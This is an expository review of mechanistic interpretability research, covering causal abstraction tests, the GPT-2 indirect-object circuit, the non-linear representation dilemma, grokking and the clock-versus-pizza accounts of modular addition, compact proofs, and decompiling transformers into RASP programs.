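If we count any output above 0.5 as "yes" and everything else as "no", the logical account correctly predicts the results of all 32 swaps, for an IIA of 100%. If we compare the numbers themselves, it is right on 20, for an IIA of 62.5%. The sum-and-carry account predicts the exact number for all 32. It also explains why the network computes exclusive or, because the sum of two one-digit binary numbers minus twice the carry is the digit that stays in the column.

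So the same account of a network can pass or fail depending on what counts as the output. Someone who uses the network to make a yes-or-no decision can rely on the logical account, while someone who feeds y into another calculation would get wrong results. Neither choice of output is wrong, but the choice has to be stated with any claim about the account. For example, Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that decides whether two pairs of inputs are both matched or both mismatched, and they count an output of zero or less as "yes".

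A score below 100% does not necessarily refute a symbolic account. Suppose a network correctly judges whether two objects are the same or different, except for one pair of different objects that it treats as the same. An algorithm that includes this exception would fit the network better than the simple rule. The simple rule may still be the better explanation, because it lets us call the exception an error.

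### The other name in the sentence

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) reports interventions on a real language model, GPT-2 small. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary", the indirect object. The researchers traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that one name has occurred twice. Others steer attention away from that name, and a final group, the name movers, copies the remaining name to the output. What the circuit does can be stated as a rule: find the names, discard the repeated one and output the one that is left.

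They judged the circuit by the gap between the model's scores for the two names. To test faithfulness, they replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations from similar sentences about other people, and the circuit alone kept 87% of the gap. To test completeness, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, because the damage should be equal if the circuit contains everything that matters. To test minimality, they required that removing each head make a noticeable difference once some set of other heads was gone.

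The minimality test is worded oddly because removing the name movers shrank the gap by only about 5%, as other heads that had done little before took over the copying. Plain ablation would have made the name movers seem hardly to matter. The circuit passed the minimality test but failed the completeness test. A search for difficult cases found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the whole model very differently, so the account still omitted some of what the model does.

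Later work has qualified the result. In 2024, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found that faithfulness scores change a good deal with small choices in the ablation method, such as which average to substitute. The 87% figure therefore depends on the test method as well as the circuit. Sun and Toneva (2026) report in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that Merullo and colleagues found the same circuit in GPT-2 medium as in GPT-2 small. But Tigges and colleagues found a different circuit in the Pythia models, a public series of language models. That circuit stays the same across model sizes, although larger models need more components for it. A rule that fits one family of models may therefore misdescribe how another does the same task.

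### Any algorithm, any network

Wang and colleagues could identify whole attention heads, but the variables of a symbolic account often don't correspond to separate parts of a network. Geiger and colleagues discuss a network that learned a test from animal psychology. The network sees two pairs of objects and has to answer "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Some psychologists thought that only a symbolic system could learn this in a way that carries over to new objects. Researchers found no group of neurons that represented whether the first pair matched, but they found this variable when they rotated the layer, that is, described the same activations along different axes.

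A reversible function called an alignment map, φ, redescribes the network's activations in new coordinates. To swap a variable, a researcher applies φ to the base and source activations, replaces some of the base's new coordinates with the source's, converts the result back with the inverse of φ and runs the rest of the network. Distributed alignment search adjusts φ until the swaps produce the outputs that the account predicts. Restricting φ to rotations limits how far the search can force a match.

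Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if φ can be any reversible function at all. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task, provided that swaps use only values that real inputs can produce. The proof needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all texts and all digital images are.
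- No two inputs lead to the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activations that would produce it.
- The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm a place in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answers when nobody intervenes.

The proof constructs φ one layer at a time. Since no two inputs share a pattern of activations, each pattern identifies its input, and therefore the value of every variable in the algorithm. There are only countably many such patterns but uncountably many real numbers, so φ can give each pattern a different code number in every coordinate. Any single coordinate then determines the value of whichever variable the researcher assigns to it. A swap mixes code numbers from two inputs, usually in a combination that no ordinary run produces.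 The construction has not yet fixed how φ treats these combinations, so the proof can map each one back to an unused pattern of activations that makes the network give the output the algorithm requires. The third assumption guarantees that such a pattern exists. The network then matches the algorithm perfectly, but only because φ works like a very large lookup table of correct answers.

This theorem does not apply to the three-line network, which violates the second assumption by giving (0, 1) and (1, 0) the same hidden activations. With (0, 0) as the base, an account with a variable for the first input alone predicts 0 if the variable comes from (0, 1) and 1 if it comes from (1, 0). No map can produce both answers, because the two sources supply identical activations. So if a layer has destroyed information that an account needs, that is firm evidence against the account. Transformers provide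 little evidence of this kind, though. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random initial weights almost surely keep all inputs distinct.

A map that has been proved to exist may still be impossible to learn, so the same researchers tried to learn some. They began with the task about matching pairs and a network with three layers of 16 units. When φ could only rotate, the account in which the network checks each pair separately fitted the first layers much better than the third, which looked like evidence about where the network makes the comparison. When φ was itself a ten-layer network, the difference disappeared and IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. With the most complex maps, even untrained networks with random weights scored over 80%. The exception was the account in which the network copies the first object into a variable, which scored about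 50% with every map. Further experiments suggested that the object was present in the network but φ was too small to extract it.

The results for language models were more extreme. The task was again to name the indirect object, and the algorithm had a single variable recording whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. The researchers could align it with Pythia models of every size they tried, from 31 to 410 million parameters, including the two smallest, which never learn the task. Before any training, the alignment was perfect. The largest model begins to get the answers right at about training step 3,000, but an eight-layer φ gave a nearly perfect score from the start. An account that fits equally well before a model has a skill can hardly explain that skill. These experiments go beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task.

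A further experiment suggests a defence, which is to withhold whole classes of inputs from the search for φ. When the sentences used to train and test φ contained different names, IIA was low, so the map had captured something about particular names and not a general variable. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a map that works on new kinds of input can be learned from limited data, so this test is much harder than withholding random examples. Geiger and colleagues likewise think that questions about implementation are best studied together with questions about generalisation and prediction.

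### Are linear maps safe?

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. The general proof then no longer works, and in the largest Pythia model the scores for linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy. But this restriction is justified only if networks store their variables linearly, and some evidence suggests that they don't always. Csordás and colleagues found small recurrent networks that store sequences in onion-like layers, with a symbol's position given by the size of a vector rather than its direction. Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss real variables, but if they allow any map they will find variables that aren't there, and no principle determines how much complexity to allow in between. Sutter and colleagues note that the same problem arose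 in the older debate about how powerful a probe should be and was never solved, and they advise deciding case by case.

Geiger and colleagues reported in 2025 that nobody knew of a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. This makes linear maps a reasonable starting point, but it is weak evidence that no such variable exists, because the studies they list all assumed that linear maps were enough to find any causal variable present.

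Linear maps can also find variables that the network doesn't use. In their work on parasite features, Sutter and colleagues tested a deliberately absurd rule on a Pythia model: masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. A competent model of English has no reason to follow this rule, but a linear map slightly more flexible than a rotation made the model behave under intervention as if it did. The map had joined two unrelated directions, one along which activations differ by gender and one that pushes the verb towards the plural. When the researchers swapped the gender, the map moved the activations along the direction that controls the verb.

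That rule is implausible, so the researchers also tested a plausible one, that Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers using a variable for carrying the one. The base 27 + 64 involves a carry and the source 18 + 11 doesn't, so replacing the base's value of the variable with the source's should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to locate such a variable, but the more flexible map succeeded. A study that stopped there would have reported that the model uses a carry variable. However, when the researchers removed the two dimensions that the map had found, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. They concede that other parts might have compensated, as the backup heads did in GPT-2. In the three-line network, by contrast, the carry is the unit h2, and removing it makes the answer at (1, 1) wrong.

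Makelov and colleagues had already reported a similar result in 2024. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine variable can also lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so using such directions doesn't prove that a variable is spurious. The point is fair, but a successful swap shows only that a direction can control the output. Anyone who claims to have found a variable still needs other evidence, such as the effect of removing the direction, that the network normally relies on it.

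### More than one account

Several accounts may pass even a sound test. If we cut the three-line network's output at 0.5, "OR and not AND" and the sum minus twice the carry both score 100%. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues examined how common such ties are, using small networks that compute logical functions because they could list all the candidate explanations. They found ties of every kind they looked for: several circuits in one network could reproduce its behaviour, a single circuit could have several interpretations, several algorithms could pass the causal tests on the same network, and one algorithm could pass in different parts of the network. Researchers have also proposed rival accounts of networks trained on the mathematics of groups, so the problem extends beyond small logical networks.

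Méloux and colleagues suggest that an account may not need to be unique. If people want to predict or control a network, any account that lets them do so is enough. This is reasonable when the rival accounts agree about every case that matters. The two accounts of the three-line network give the same yes-or-no answers under all 32 swaps, so a user who only wants those answers has no reason to prefer one. If rivals disagree about an intervention, however, someone can carry it out and reject at least one of them.

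Sun and Toneva test whether two models share an account without choosing what that account is. They make variants of a model by altering parts outside its circuit, so the variants should still do the task in the same way. They measure closeness by how well a linear transformation turns one set of activations into the other. If two models work alike, a model should be no closer to its own variants than to the other model. Their score, congruity, is 1 when the models can't be told apart by closeness and 0 when they always can.

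They calibrated the score on transformers whose workings they knew. They generated 100 transformers from each of six hand-written programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs do this by sorting and two by counting. Average congruity was 0.43 among the sorting programs but 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the indirect object task, it was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This fits the earlier finding that the families use different circuits. The method would be useful for extending an explanation of a small model to a large one, but it depends on somebody having identified the circuits correctly. It also measures similarity linearly, so it doesn't avoid the dilemma.

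*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for choosing between accounts. An explanation should assign a meaning to each component of a network, and combining the meanings in the same way as the components should give the behaviour of the whole. A reader should also be able to reconstruct from the explanation what each component computes, within a stated tolerance. Among the explanations that meet this condition, the best has the shortest total description.

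The requirement about components distinguishes the two explanations of the three-line network. OR is true whether h1 is 1 or 2, so the best single estimate of h1 in those cases, 1.5, is off by 0.5. "OR and not AND" therefore fails at any tolerance below 0.5, while the sum and the carry give the values of both hidden units exactly for on/off inputs. The preference for short descriptions also offers an answer to the triviality theorem. Gauderis and colleagues include the description of how a network's components connect to human concepts in the length of the explanation, so an alignment map that works as a table of right answers would make the explanation about as long as the table.

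They offer a framework, but nobody has yet used it to settle a dispute about a large model. Its weak point is how it measures the length of an explanation. The length of a description of the network's components and wiring can be calculated, but the length of the description needed to relate them to human concepts varies with the reader. They therefore minimise the first length in the hope of reducing the total. They prove that this works if their code gives shorter descriptions to the components that people find easier to understand. Choosing such a code requires a judgement about people that can't be made by measuring the network.

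## Has any trained network been fully explained?

The best candidate is a small transformer that performs modular addition, which means adding two numbers and giving the remainder after division by a fixed number p. On a clock, p = 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, chose p = 113, a prime. Their network takes two numbers from 0 to 112 and scores each of the 113 possible answers. It has a single layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

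The network soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on unseen pairs, as if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to almost 100%. Researchers call this sudden late improvement grokking, which Power and colleagues first reported in 2022.

### Numbers as angles

Nanda and colleagues worked out the method that their network had learned. It turns each number into an angle, adds the angles, and looks for the answer whose angle matches the total. The network first looks up a vector for each input number a, which contains the cosine and sine of 2πka/p for a few whole numbers k, called frequencies. At k = 1, the numbers from 0 to p − 1 lie in order around a circle. At k = 2, each step covers twice the angle, so they go round the circle twice. The attention heads and MLP neurons then compute the cosine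 and sine of the combined angle, using identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

A full turn leaves an angle unchanged, so adding angles takes the remainder automatically. Finally, the network scores each candidate answer c by

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

where the sum runs over its frequencies. Every cosine equals 1 if c is the right answer, and is less than 1 if it isn't.

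Suppose p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4, and the network uses the frequencies 1 and 2. The right answer is 2, because 5 + 4 = 9, and 9 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 2.

| c | k = 1 | k = 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

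The right answer scores 2, and the neighbouring answers, 1 and 3, each score about 0.40. With k = 1 alone, the right answer would lead by only 0.38 instead of 1.60. When p is 113, a single frequency gives a lead of only about 0.0015, so using several would make the network's choice more reliable. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

### Weights, activations and ablations

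Nanda and colleagues found the first evidence in the network's weights. They broke the table of input vectors down into waves and found that only six of the 56 possible frequencies had any noticeable size. Later parts of the network used five of those six. The matrix that turns neuron activations into scores consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder was under 0.55% of the matrix's size.

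The activations also matched the explanation. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a single-frequency formula captured over 85% of the variation in activity. Along the ten directions, between 93% and 98% of the variation matched the predicted cosine or sine of the combined angle. The scoring formula, with a fitted weight for each frequency, accounted for 95% of the variation in the final scores.

The researchers then altered the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Removing everything else from the scores lowered the loss by 70%. When they removed the ten directions from the MLP activations, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability. They also replaced the activity of the 433 neurons with the formulas meant to describe it. Accuracy didn't change and the loss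 rose by only 3%. This is a more direct check than an interchange intervention, which requires no formula for the activations.

The network does slightly better without the parts that the formula omits, so those parts don't contribute to its skill, but they still affect its scores in ways the formula doesn't predict. The replacement test also left the other 79 neurons unchanged. Nanda and colleagues therefore gave a more complete explanation of how the network adds than of the network as a whole.

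Their account also held up in a test they had not used to develop it. They measured the five frequencies throughout training to see what happened before the sudden improvement. The network memorised the training pairs in the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000, the angle method gradually took over on the training pairs, while the loss on unseen pairs barely moved. After that, the memorised answers faded and the network succeeded on new pairs. Weight decay, a rule that steadily shrinks weights during training, seems to have driven the change, since the networks never grokked without it or a similar constraint. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) offers the hypothesis that only two families of circuits, one generalising and one memorising, matter for the loss in this task.

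### Clock or pizza?

Adding angles requires multiplying cosines and sines, which a single ReLU neuron can't do. Attention can multiply, because it scales the information it copies by weights that also depend on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) therefore trained transformers to add modulo p = 59, some with ordinary attention and others with attention fixed at a constant value. Both kinds learned to add. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the transformers with ordinary attention used the method Nanda and colleagues had described, and that the others used a new one. They called the first method the clock and the second the pizza.

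In the pizza method, the network averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so finding the line gives the answer. This requires absolute values, which two ReLU units can compute, but no multiplication. The method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint falls near the centre, where all the lines meet. Its score therefore multiplies each cosine by |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|. With p = 7 and k = 1, the pairs (1, 1), (5, 4), (0, 2) and (3, 6) all have the answer 2. The clock method scores that answer 1 for every pair, while the pizza method scores it 1, 0.90, 0.62 and 0.22 respectively.

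Zhong and colleagues tested this difference by restricting the fixed-attention network to one frequency at a time and comparing its scores with both formulas. The pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation and the clock formula for about 75%. A single circle gave the right answer for 32.8% of pairs, while three together reached 91.4%, because each circle fails on different pairs.

Zhong and colleagues also found networks that neither formula describes. Among one-layer transformers that answered every validation pair correctly, only 34.31% arranged the numbers in circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% for deeper ones. Others arranged them along lines or looping curves in three dimensions, which Zhong and colleagues left for future study. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circular arrangement a robust regularity and cites Zhong and colleagues among its evidence. Zhong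 and colleagues used a strict test for circles, but their counts still make the arrangement look less general than that description suggests.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. They re-examined a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both, the input to each first-layer neuron is roughly the sum, not the product, of a cosine that depends on *a* and one that depends on *b*. They prove that this produces the pizza method's disc of midpoints if the two cosines are aligned. Two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation in both networks, as expected for a disc, and hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results. A design that keeps the two input vectors separate produced a doughnut shape instead, but the disc is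 a flattened version of the doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

The original measurements still show a difference between the two networks. Zhong and colleagues measured 0.17 for their pizza network and 0.85 for their clock network, on a scale where 0 means that the right answer's score depends entirely on the distance between a and b. Whether the networks use the same algorithm depends partly on which stage of the computation is compared and how much two algorithms can differ and still count as the same.

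McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, propose a more general description that covers both. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A prime has no factors to divide by in this way, but each frequency can still narrow down the answer. In the table above, the k = 1 column is positive for 1, 2 and 3, and the k = 2 column for 2, 5 and 6, so only the right answer, 2, is positive in both. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed to give the right answer a comfortable lead grows only with the logarithm of p, and the networks they trained followed that pattern.

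This description covers more networks than the clock or the pizza because it doesn't specify how the weights carry out each step. The simplest networks use all of the roughly p/2 available frequencies, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why adding a layer or a trainable table of input vectors reduces that to a handful. They also don't know how many neurons each frequency requires. To explain how ReLU neurons produce the effect of multiplication, Yip and colleagues suggested in 2024 that the MLP layer of a pizza network approximates an integral, with each neuron supplying the area of one rectangle under the curve.

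*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that the periodic features and trigonometric identities found in transformers that read numbers as tokens also appear in an image generator that grokked modular addition on pictures.

### What separately trained networks share

An explanation of a single network may describe features that result only from its random starting weights. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looks for what networks trained separately on the same task have in common. Schiffman searches a layer for directions along which the activations vary a lot and that strongly affect the output. If the network still works when only those directions remain, and its performance falls to about chance when they are removed, Schiffman calls them its algorithmic core.

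Schiffman first applied the method to three transformers that had learned to predict a simple random process with four states. Their weights had almost nothing in common. Each had a three-dimensional core within its 64-dimensional activations, and the cores were nearly perpendicular to one another. But the cores carried the same information, with correlations of about 0.99 after a change of coordinates, and each reproduced the mathematical pattern of the process.

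Three more transformers learned modular addition with p = 53, and their cores formed as they grokked. Schiffman fitted a linear map to how each core changes when a number increases by one. Before grokking, the map had no clear pattern, but afterwards it consisted of rotations. This is good independent support for the angle account because the fitting didn't assume rotations, whereas Nanda and colleagues had to guess the mechanism before they could test for it. However, the three networks used different sets of rotations, so the five frequencies in the original study were specific to that run.

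They may also have depended on when training stopped. When Schiffman trained for ten times as long with weight decay still on, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to 50, and the number of rotations approached 26, the most that p = 53 allows. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task stayed about the same, but far more had to be removed before the network failed. When Schiffman switched off weight decay after grokking, the cores stayed compact.

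Weight decay favours spreading work across many rotations, even though it is supposed to make networks simpler, because it penalises the sum of the squared weights. If one rotation does a job at strength 1, the penalty is 1. If two equally useful rotations do it at strength ½ each, the penalty is ¼ + ¼ = ½, and with 26 it is 1/26. Real rotations aren't equally useful, so the best strengths differ, but using all of them still lowers the penalty. The solution with the smallest penalty is therefore not the one with the shortest description, and more training can make a network harder to describe without changing what it can do.

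Schiffman also looked for cores in six language models, from the smallest GPT-2 to a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. In each, a single direction largely controlled whether the model chose a singular or a plural verb. Reversing the direction reversed the choice, and removing it made agreement worse. The supposed carry variable in Llama 3.1 had failed the removal test. But verb agreement is only a tiny part of what such models can do.

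### Rearranging five objects

Modular addition is one example of a group, which is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them and a way to undo every combination. Another group consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Carrying out two rearrangements in a row is equivalent to a single rearrangement, which the network has to predict. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) trains on 40% of the 14,400 ordered pairs and tests on the other 8,640. The test pairs combine rearrangements from the training set in new ways, so a network can succeed only by learning the rule.

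Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks use a single method for every group. Mathematicians can assign a matrix to each element of a group so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. For modular addition, these matrices are rotations, and the method reduces to adding angles. By their account, the network looks up a matrix for each input, multiplies them in its MLP layer, and scores each candidate by the sum of the diagonal entries of a further matrix, which is largest for the right answer. In the network they examined most closely, two of the six non-trivial sets of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the scores, and using only those two reduced the loss on test pairs by 70%. Different runs used different sets, as with Schiffman's rotations.

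Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, reverse-engineered networks trained on the same problem and found a different algorithm, which uses groupings called cosets. One coset, for instance, consists of the 24 rearrangements that move the first object to second place. If one rearrangement moves the first object to fourth place and the next moves whatever is in fourth place to second, the combination belongs to that coset. Enough facts of this kind identify the answer, so the network doesn't need to multiply matrices.

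The two accounts are hard to tell apart from scores alone. For the larger set of matrices, the diagonal sum equals the number of objects that the candidate and the right answer send to the same place, minus one. The right answer scores 4, and a candidate with two objects swapped scores 2. A network that counted matching places would rank the candidates the same way. The 84.8% is therefore good evidence about what the network computes at the end, but the dispute is about how the hidden layer produces that result.

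McCracken and colleagues side with Stander and colleagues and suspect that networks trained on any group use exact or approximate cosets. But they tested only modular addition, and they acknowledge that they haven't explored the groups between addition modulo a prime and the full set of rearrangements. Wu, Jaburi, Drori and Gross (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, looked for structure that both earlier accounts had missed. They found that the matrices matter mainly through small sets of vectors, which the matrices rearrange within each set. These sets are closely related to cosets, which explains why each side had found evidence for its own account. To check whether their account was better, Wu and colleagues needed a measure that didn't rely on how well a formula correlates with the scores.

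### Explanations that shorten a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) provided such a measure in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They judge an explanation by how much it shortens a proof that a network's accuracy is at least a given level. The longest proof consists of running the network on every input and counting the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network, but it is impossible when there are too many inputs. Understanding the network can shorten the proof by letting one argument cover many inputs.

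In the example with p = 7, the formula's scores depend only on how far a candidate is from the right answer, so six comparisons cover all 49 pairs of inputs. The right answer leads by at least 1.60 in each. Suppose someone can prove from the weights that the network's real scores never differ from the formula's by more than 0.5. Errors could then reduce the lead by at most 1.0, so the network must be right on every pair. If they can prove only a limit of 1.0, errors could reduce the lead by 2.0, and the proof can't guarantee correct answers, even if the network never makes a mistake.

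A proof is a much stricter test of an incomplete explanation than an ablation is. Nanda and colleagues could remove what their formula left out and see that the loss fell. Someone writing a proof has to assume that everything unexplained does as much harm as possible on every input, unless the proof uses more computation to rule that out. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 small transformers that pick the largest number from a short list. Shorter proofs generally required more understanding of the network, and more faithful accounts gave tighter guarantees. The main difficulty was noise without apparent structure, because worst-case allowances for it add up from one part of the network to the next.

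Wu and colleagues applied this measure to the networks that combine rearrangements. Their proof needed about a third of the computation required to run every pair, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for somewhat less than half of the networks they trained. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from either earlier account. Their account has that advantage, but the proof doesn't show whether it is right for the other networks, since a weak guarantee can mean that the account is wrong or just that the limits on the error are too loose. A compact proof can also be unreadable, because compactness measures how much computation an explanation saves, and a computer may check thousands of cases that no person would want to follow.

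### Why these tasks are favourable

A full explanation might also have to cover how the network came to work as it does. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when a network would grok. Schiffman has since derived a formula in which the delay before grokking is inversely proportional to weight decay and, for large p, to p. It fits the experiments closely, and networks with p = 11, 13 and 17 still hadn't grokked after 50,000 steps. But two of its constants have to be measured from trained networks, so it is better for describing a pattern across runs than for using a new kind of network's design to predict when it will grok.

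Modular addition has several advantages for researchers that other skills lack. They can list every input, and an exact rule determines each right answer. One circuit performs nearly all of the computation, whereas a language model uses many circuits, even for addition. The mathematics needed for the explanation also already existed, while face recognition has no such ready-made mathematics. The explanation uses cosines, which aren't familiar concepts in addition, but any mathematician can recognise them.

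Sun and Toneva argue that interpreting a network that solves a complex task is at least as hard as designing an algorithm for that task by hand. People could write a program for modular addition long before any network learned it, but they turned to deep learning for translation and face recognition because they had failed to write good programs for those tasks. Even for modular addition, where researchers knew what a correct algorithm must do, they needed a great deal of manual work to find the network's method, and they still disagree about some of its steps.

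## Can readable programs be extracted from networks?

A general procedure for turning trained networks into readable programs would save most of the manual work that modular addition required. Researchers have been building such procedures since the early 1990s. Some use only a network's outputs, while others translate its weights or change how it is trained.

### Rules, trees, automata and formulas

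In 1993, Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik extracted rules from networks that recognise features of DNA. They built each network from hand-written rules and trained it on examples, which adjusted the weights. To extract the improved rules, they sorted the weights entering each unit into groups of similar size, replaced each weight with its group's average and dropped the groups that made no difference. A unit with five equal weights might be described as "active if at least three of these five conditions hold". The rules were about as accurate as the networks, but they were readable only because each unit kept roughly the meaning that the original rules had given it. The units of a network that starts from random weights have no such initial meanings.

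Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik's TREPAN (1996) takes any network that can label inputs and builds a decision tree that imitates its labels, without using the network's weights. When a branch has too few examples for choosing the next question, TREPAN generates new inputs and runs the network on them to get labels. The tree may agree with the network on almost every test input, but this only shows that their outputs match. If the network is more complicated, the tree must also be larger or less accurate.

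Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav (2018) extracted automata from recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time and update a vector after each. A finite automaton does the same with a limited number of states and a table of moves between them. Their procedure builds a candidate automaton and compares it with a rough division of the network's vectors into states. If the two classify a string differently, the procedure runs the network on that string to determine whether to correct the automaton or refine the division. It recovered small automata for simple languages, and it also found strings that networks with perfect test scores got wrong. It can't finish when a language requires unlimited memory. For brackets nested to any depth, it produces larger and larger automata, each correct to a greater depth than the last.

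When a network models a physical system, the natural program to extract is a formula. Miles Cranmer and colleagues (2020) trained networks to predict how particles move under one another's influence, and encouraged them to pass very few numbers between each pair of particles. They then recovered the laws of force by applying symbolic regression, a computer search for short formulas that fit data, to those numbers. From a network trained on simulations of dark matter, they obtained a new formula that was more accurate than the network itself on unfamiliar data. This is useful in physics, but it means the formula and the network disagree on those data, so the formula doesn't faithfully describe the network there.

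### An exact program with 16 million lines

An exact translation is easy if its length doesn't matter. Any ReLU network is equivalent to a decision tree that tests, for each unit in turn, whether the unit's input is positive. But the tree needs a separate leaf for every combination of active and inactive units that can occur, and even a modest network can have far too many combinations to list.

Transformers have a more convenient target language, RASP, which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed in 2021. Its main operations correspond to parts of a transformer. "Select" compares positions in the text and marks which ones each position should read from, and "aggregate" averages the values found there, so together they function as an attention head. Element-wise operations transform the values at each position separately, as an MLP layer does. Other researchers later wrote Tracr, a compiler that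 turns RASP programs into transformer weights.

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* goes in the opposite direction, from transformer to program. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues define a dialect of RASP, D-RASP, and prove that a transformer of the GPT-2 type can be rewritten as a D-RASP program with exactly the same outputs. The program's variables also determine the transformer's vectors at every layer. Transformers contain layer normalisation, which divides each vector by the spread of its own numbers. The proof's one assumption is that a fixed multiplier could replace this division without changing the result.

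A program starts with two variables, the token and its position. Every attention head can copy every variable, and each copy counts as a new variable because it has taken a different path through the network. With four heads, 2 variables become 10. Splitting the MLP layer into one operation per variable doubles this to 20, and each further layer multiplies the number by ten. The number of selections grows faster, because each head has to compare every variable with every other. The full program has 56 lines for a model with one layer and four heads, and 16,201,616 lines for a model with four such layers.

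Huang and colleagues then shorten the program by intervention, training a set of gates to switch off as many inputs to its operations as possible while keeping its predictions close to the model's. They also try to replace each remaining matrix of numbers with a simple operation from a library, such as "same token" or "previous position". The 56-line and 16-million-line programs both came from models trained to name the most frequent character in a string, and both shrank to the same three lines. These lines calculate each character's share of the string, use the shares as scores and turn the scores into a prediction.

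Another program copies a list in which no item occurs twice. In plain words, its main steps are:

a1 = the token just before this one

a2 = the token at the place where a1 equals the current token

output = a2

Suppose the list is 14, 23, 6, 9, and the model has so far copied 14 and 23.

| Token | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | separator | 14 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | – | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | separator | 14 |

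The current token is 23, and a1 is 23 only under the 6, so the program outputs 6. The program treats the markers specially to start and end the copy. The items must be unique because a second 23 in the list would give the search two matches. Researchers had already found this mechanism in language models, where they call it an induction head.

A program counts as a success if it matches the model on at least 90% of test inputs. A match requires the same prediction at every position where the model was trained to answer, so one wrong item in a long list makes the whole input a failure. A successful program may still leave up to a tenth of the inputs unexplained. Huang and colleagues say they chose the threshold by common sense. Like TREPAN's agreement, the percentage measures only outputs. The evidence about the model's internals comes from how the program is built, since every line stands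 for a path through the model's weights. For the same reason, the triviality theorem, which relies on an unrestricted map, is less of a worry here.

### When a network has a short program

Huang and colleagues trained models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For each of eight algorithmic tasks, at least one model generalised to the longer inputs, and the researchers extracted a program from such a model. No model generalised on copying lists with repeated items, binary addition or judging whether a string has an even number of ones, and the researchers could not extract a program for any of these tasks. They also tried 17 simple formal languages. Models generalised on 14 of these, and the researchers extracted programs for nine of the 14. They extracted none for the three languages on which models failed to generalise.

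Extraction may fail for models that fail on long inputs because they behave erratically there, and no short program could match erratic behaviour. To test this, Huang and colleagues took six such models and required a match only on lengths where the models were nearly perfect. Extraction then worked for three of them. For the other three, the match stayed close to zero once the fixed multiplier replaced layer normalisation, so they had no short program of this kind even for inputs they handled correctly.

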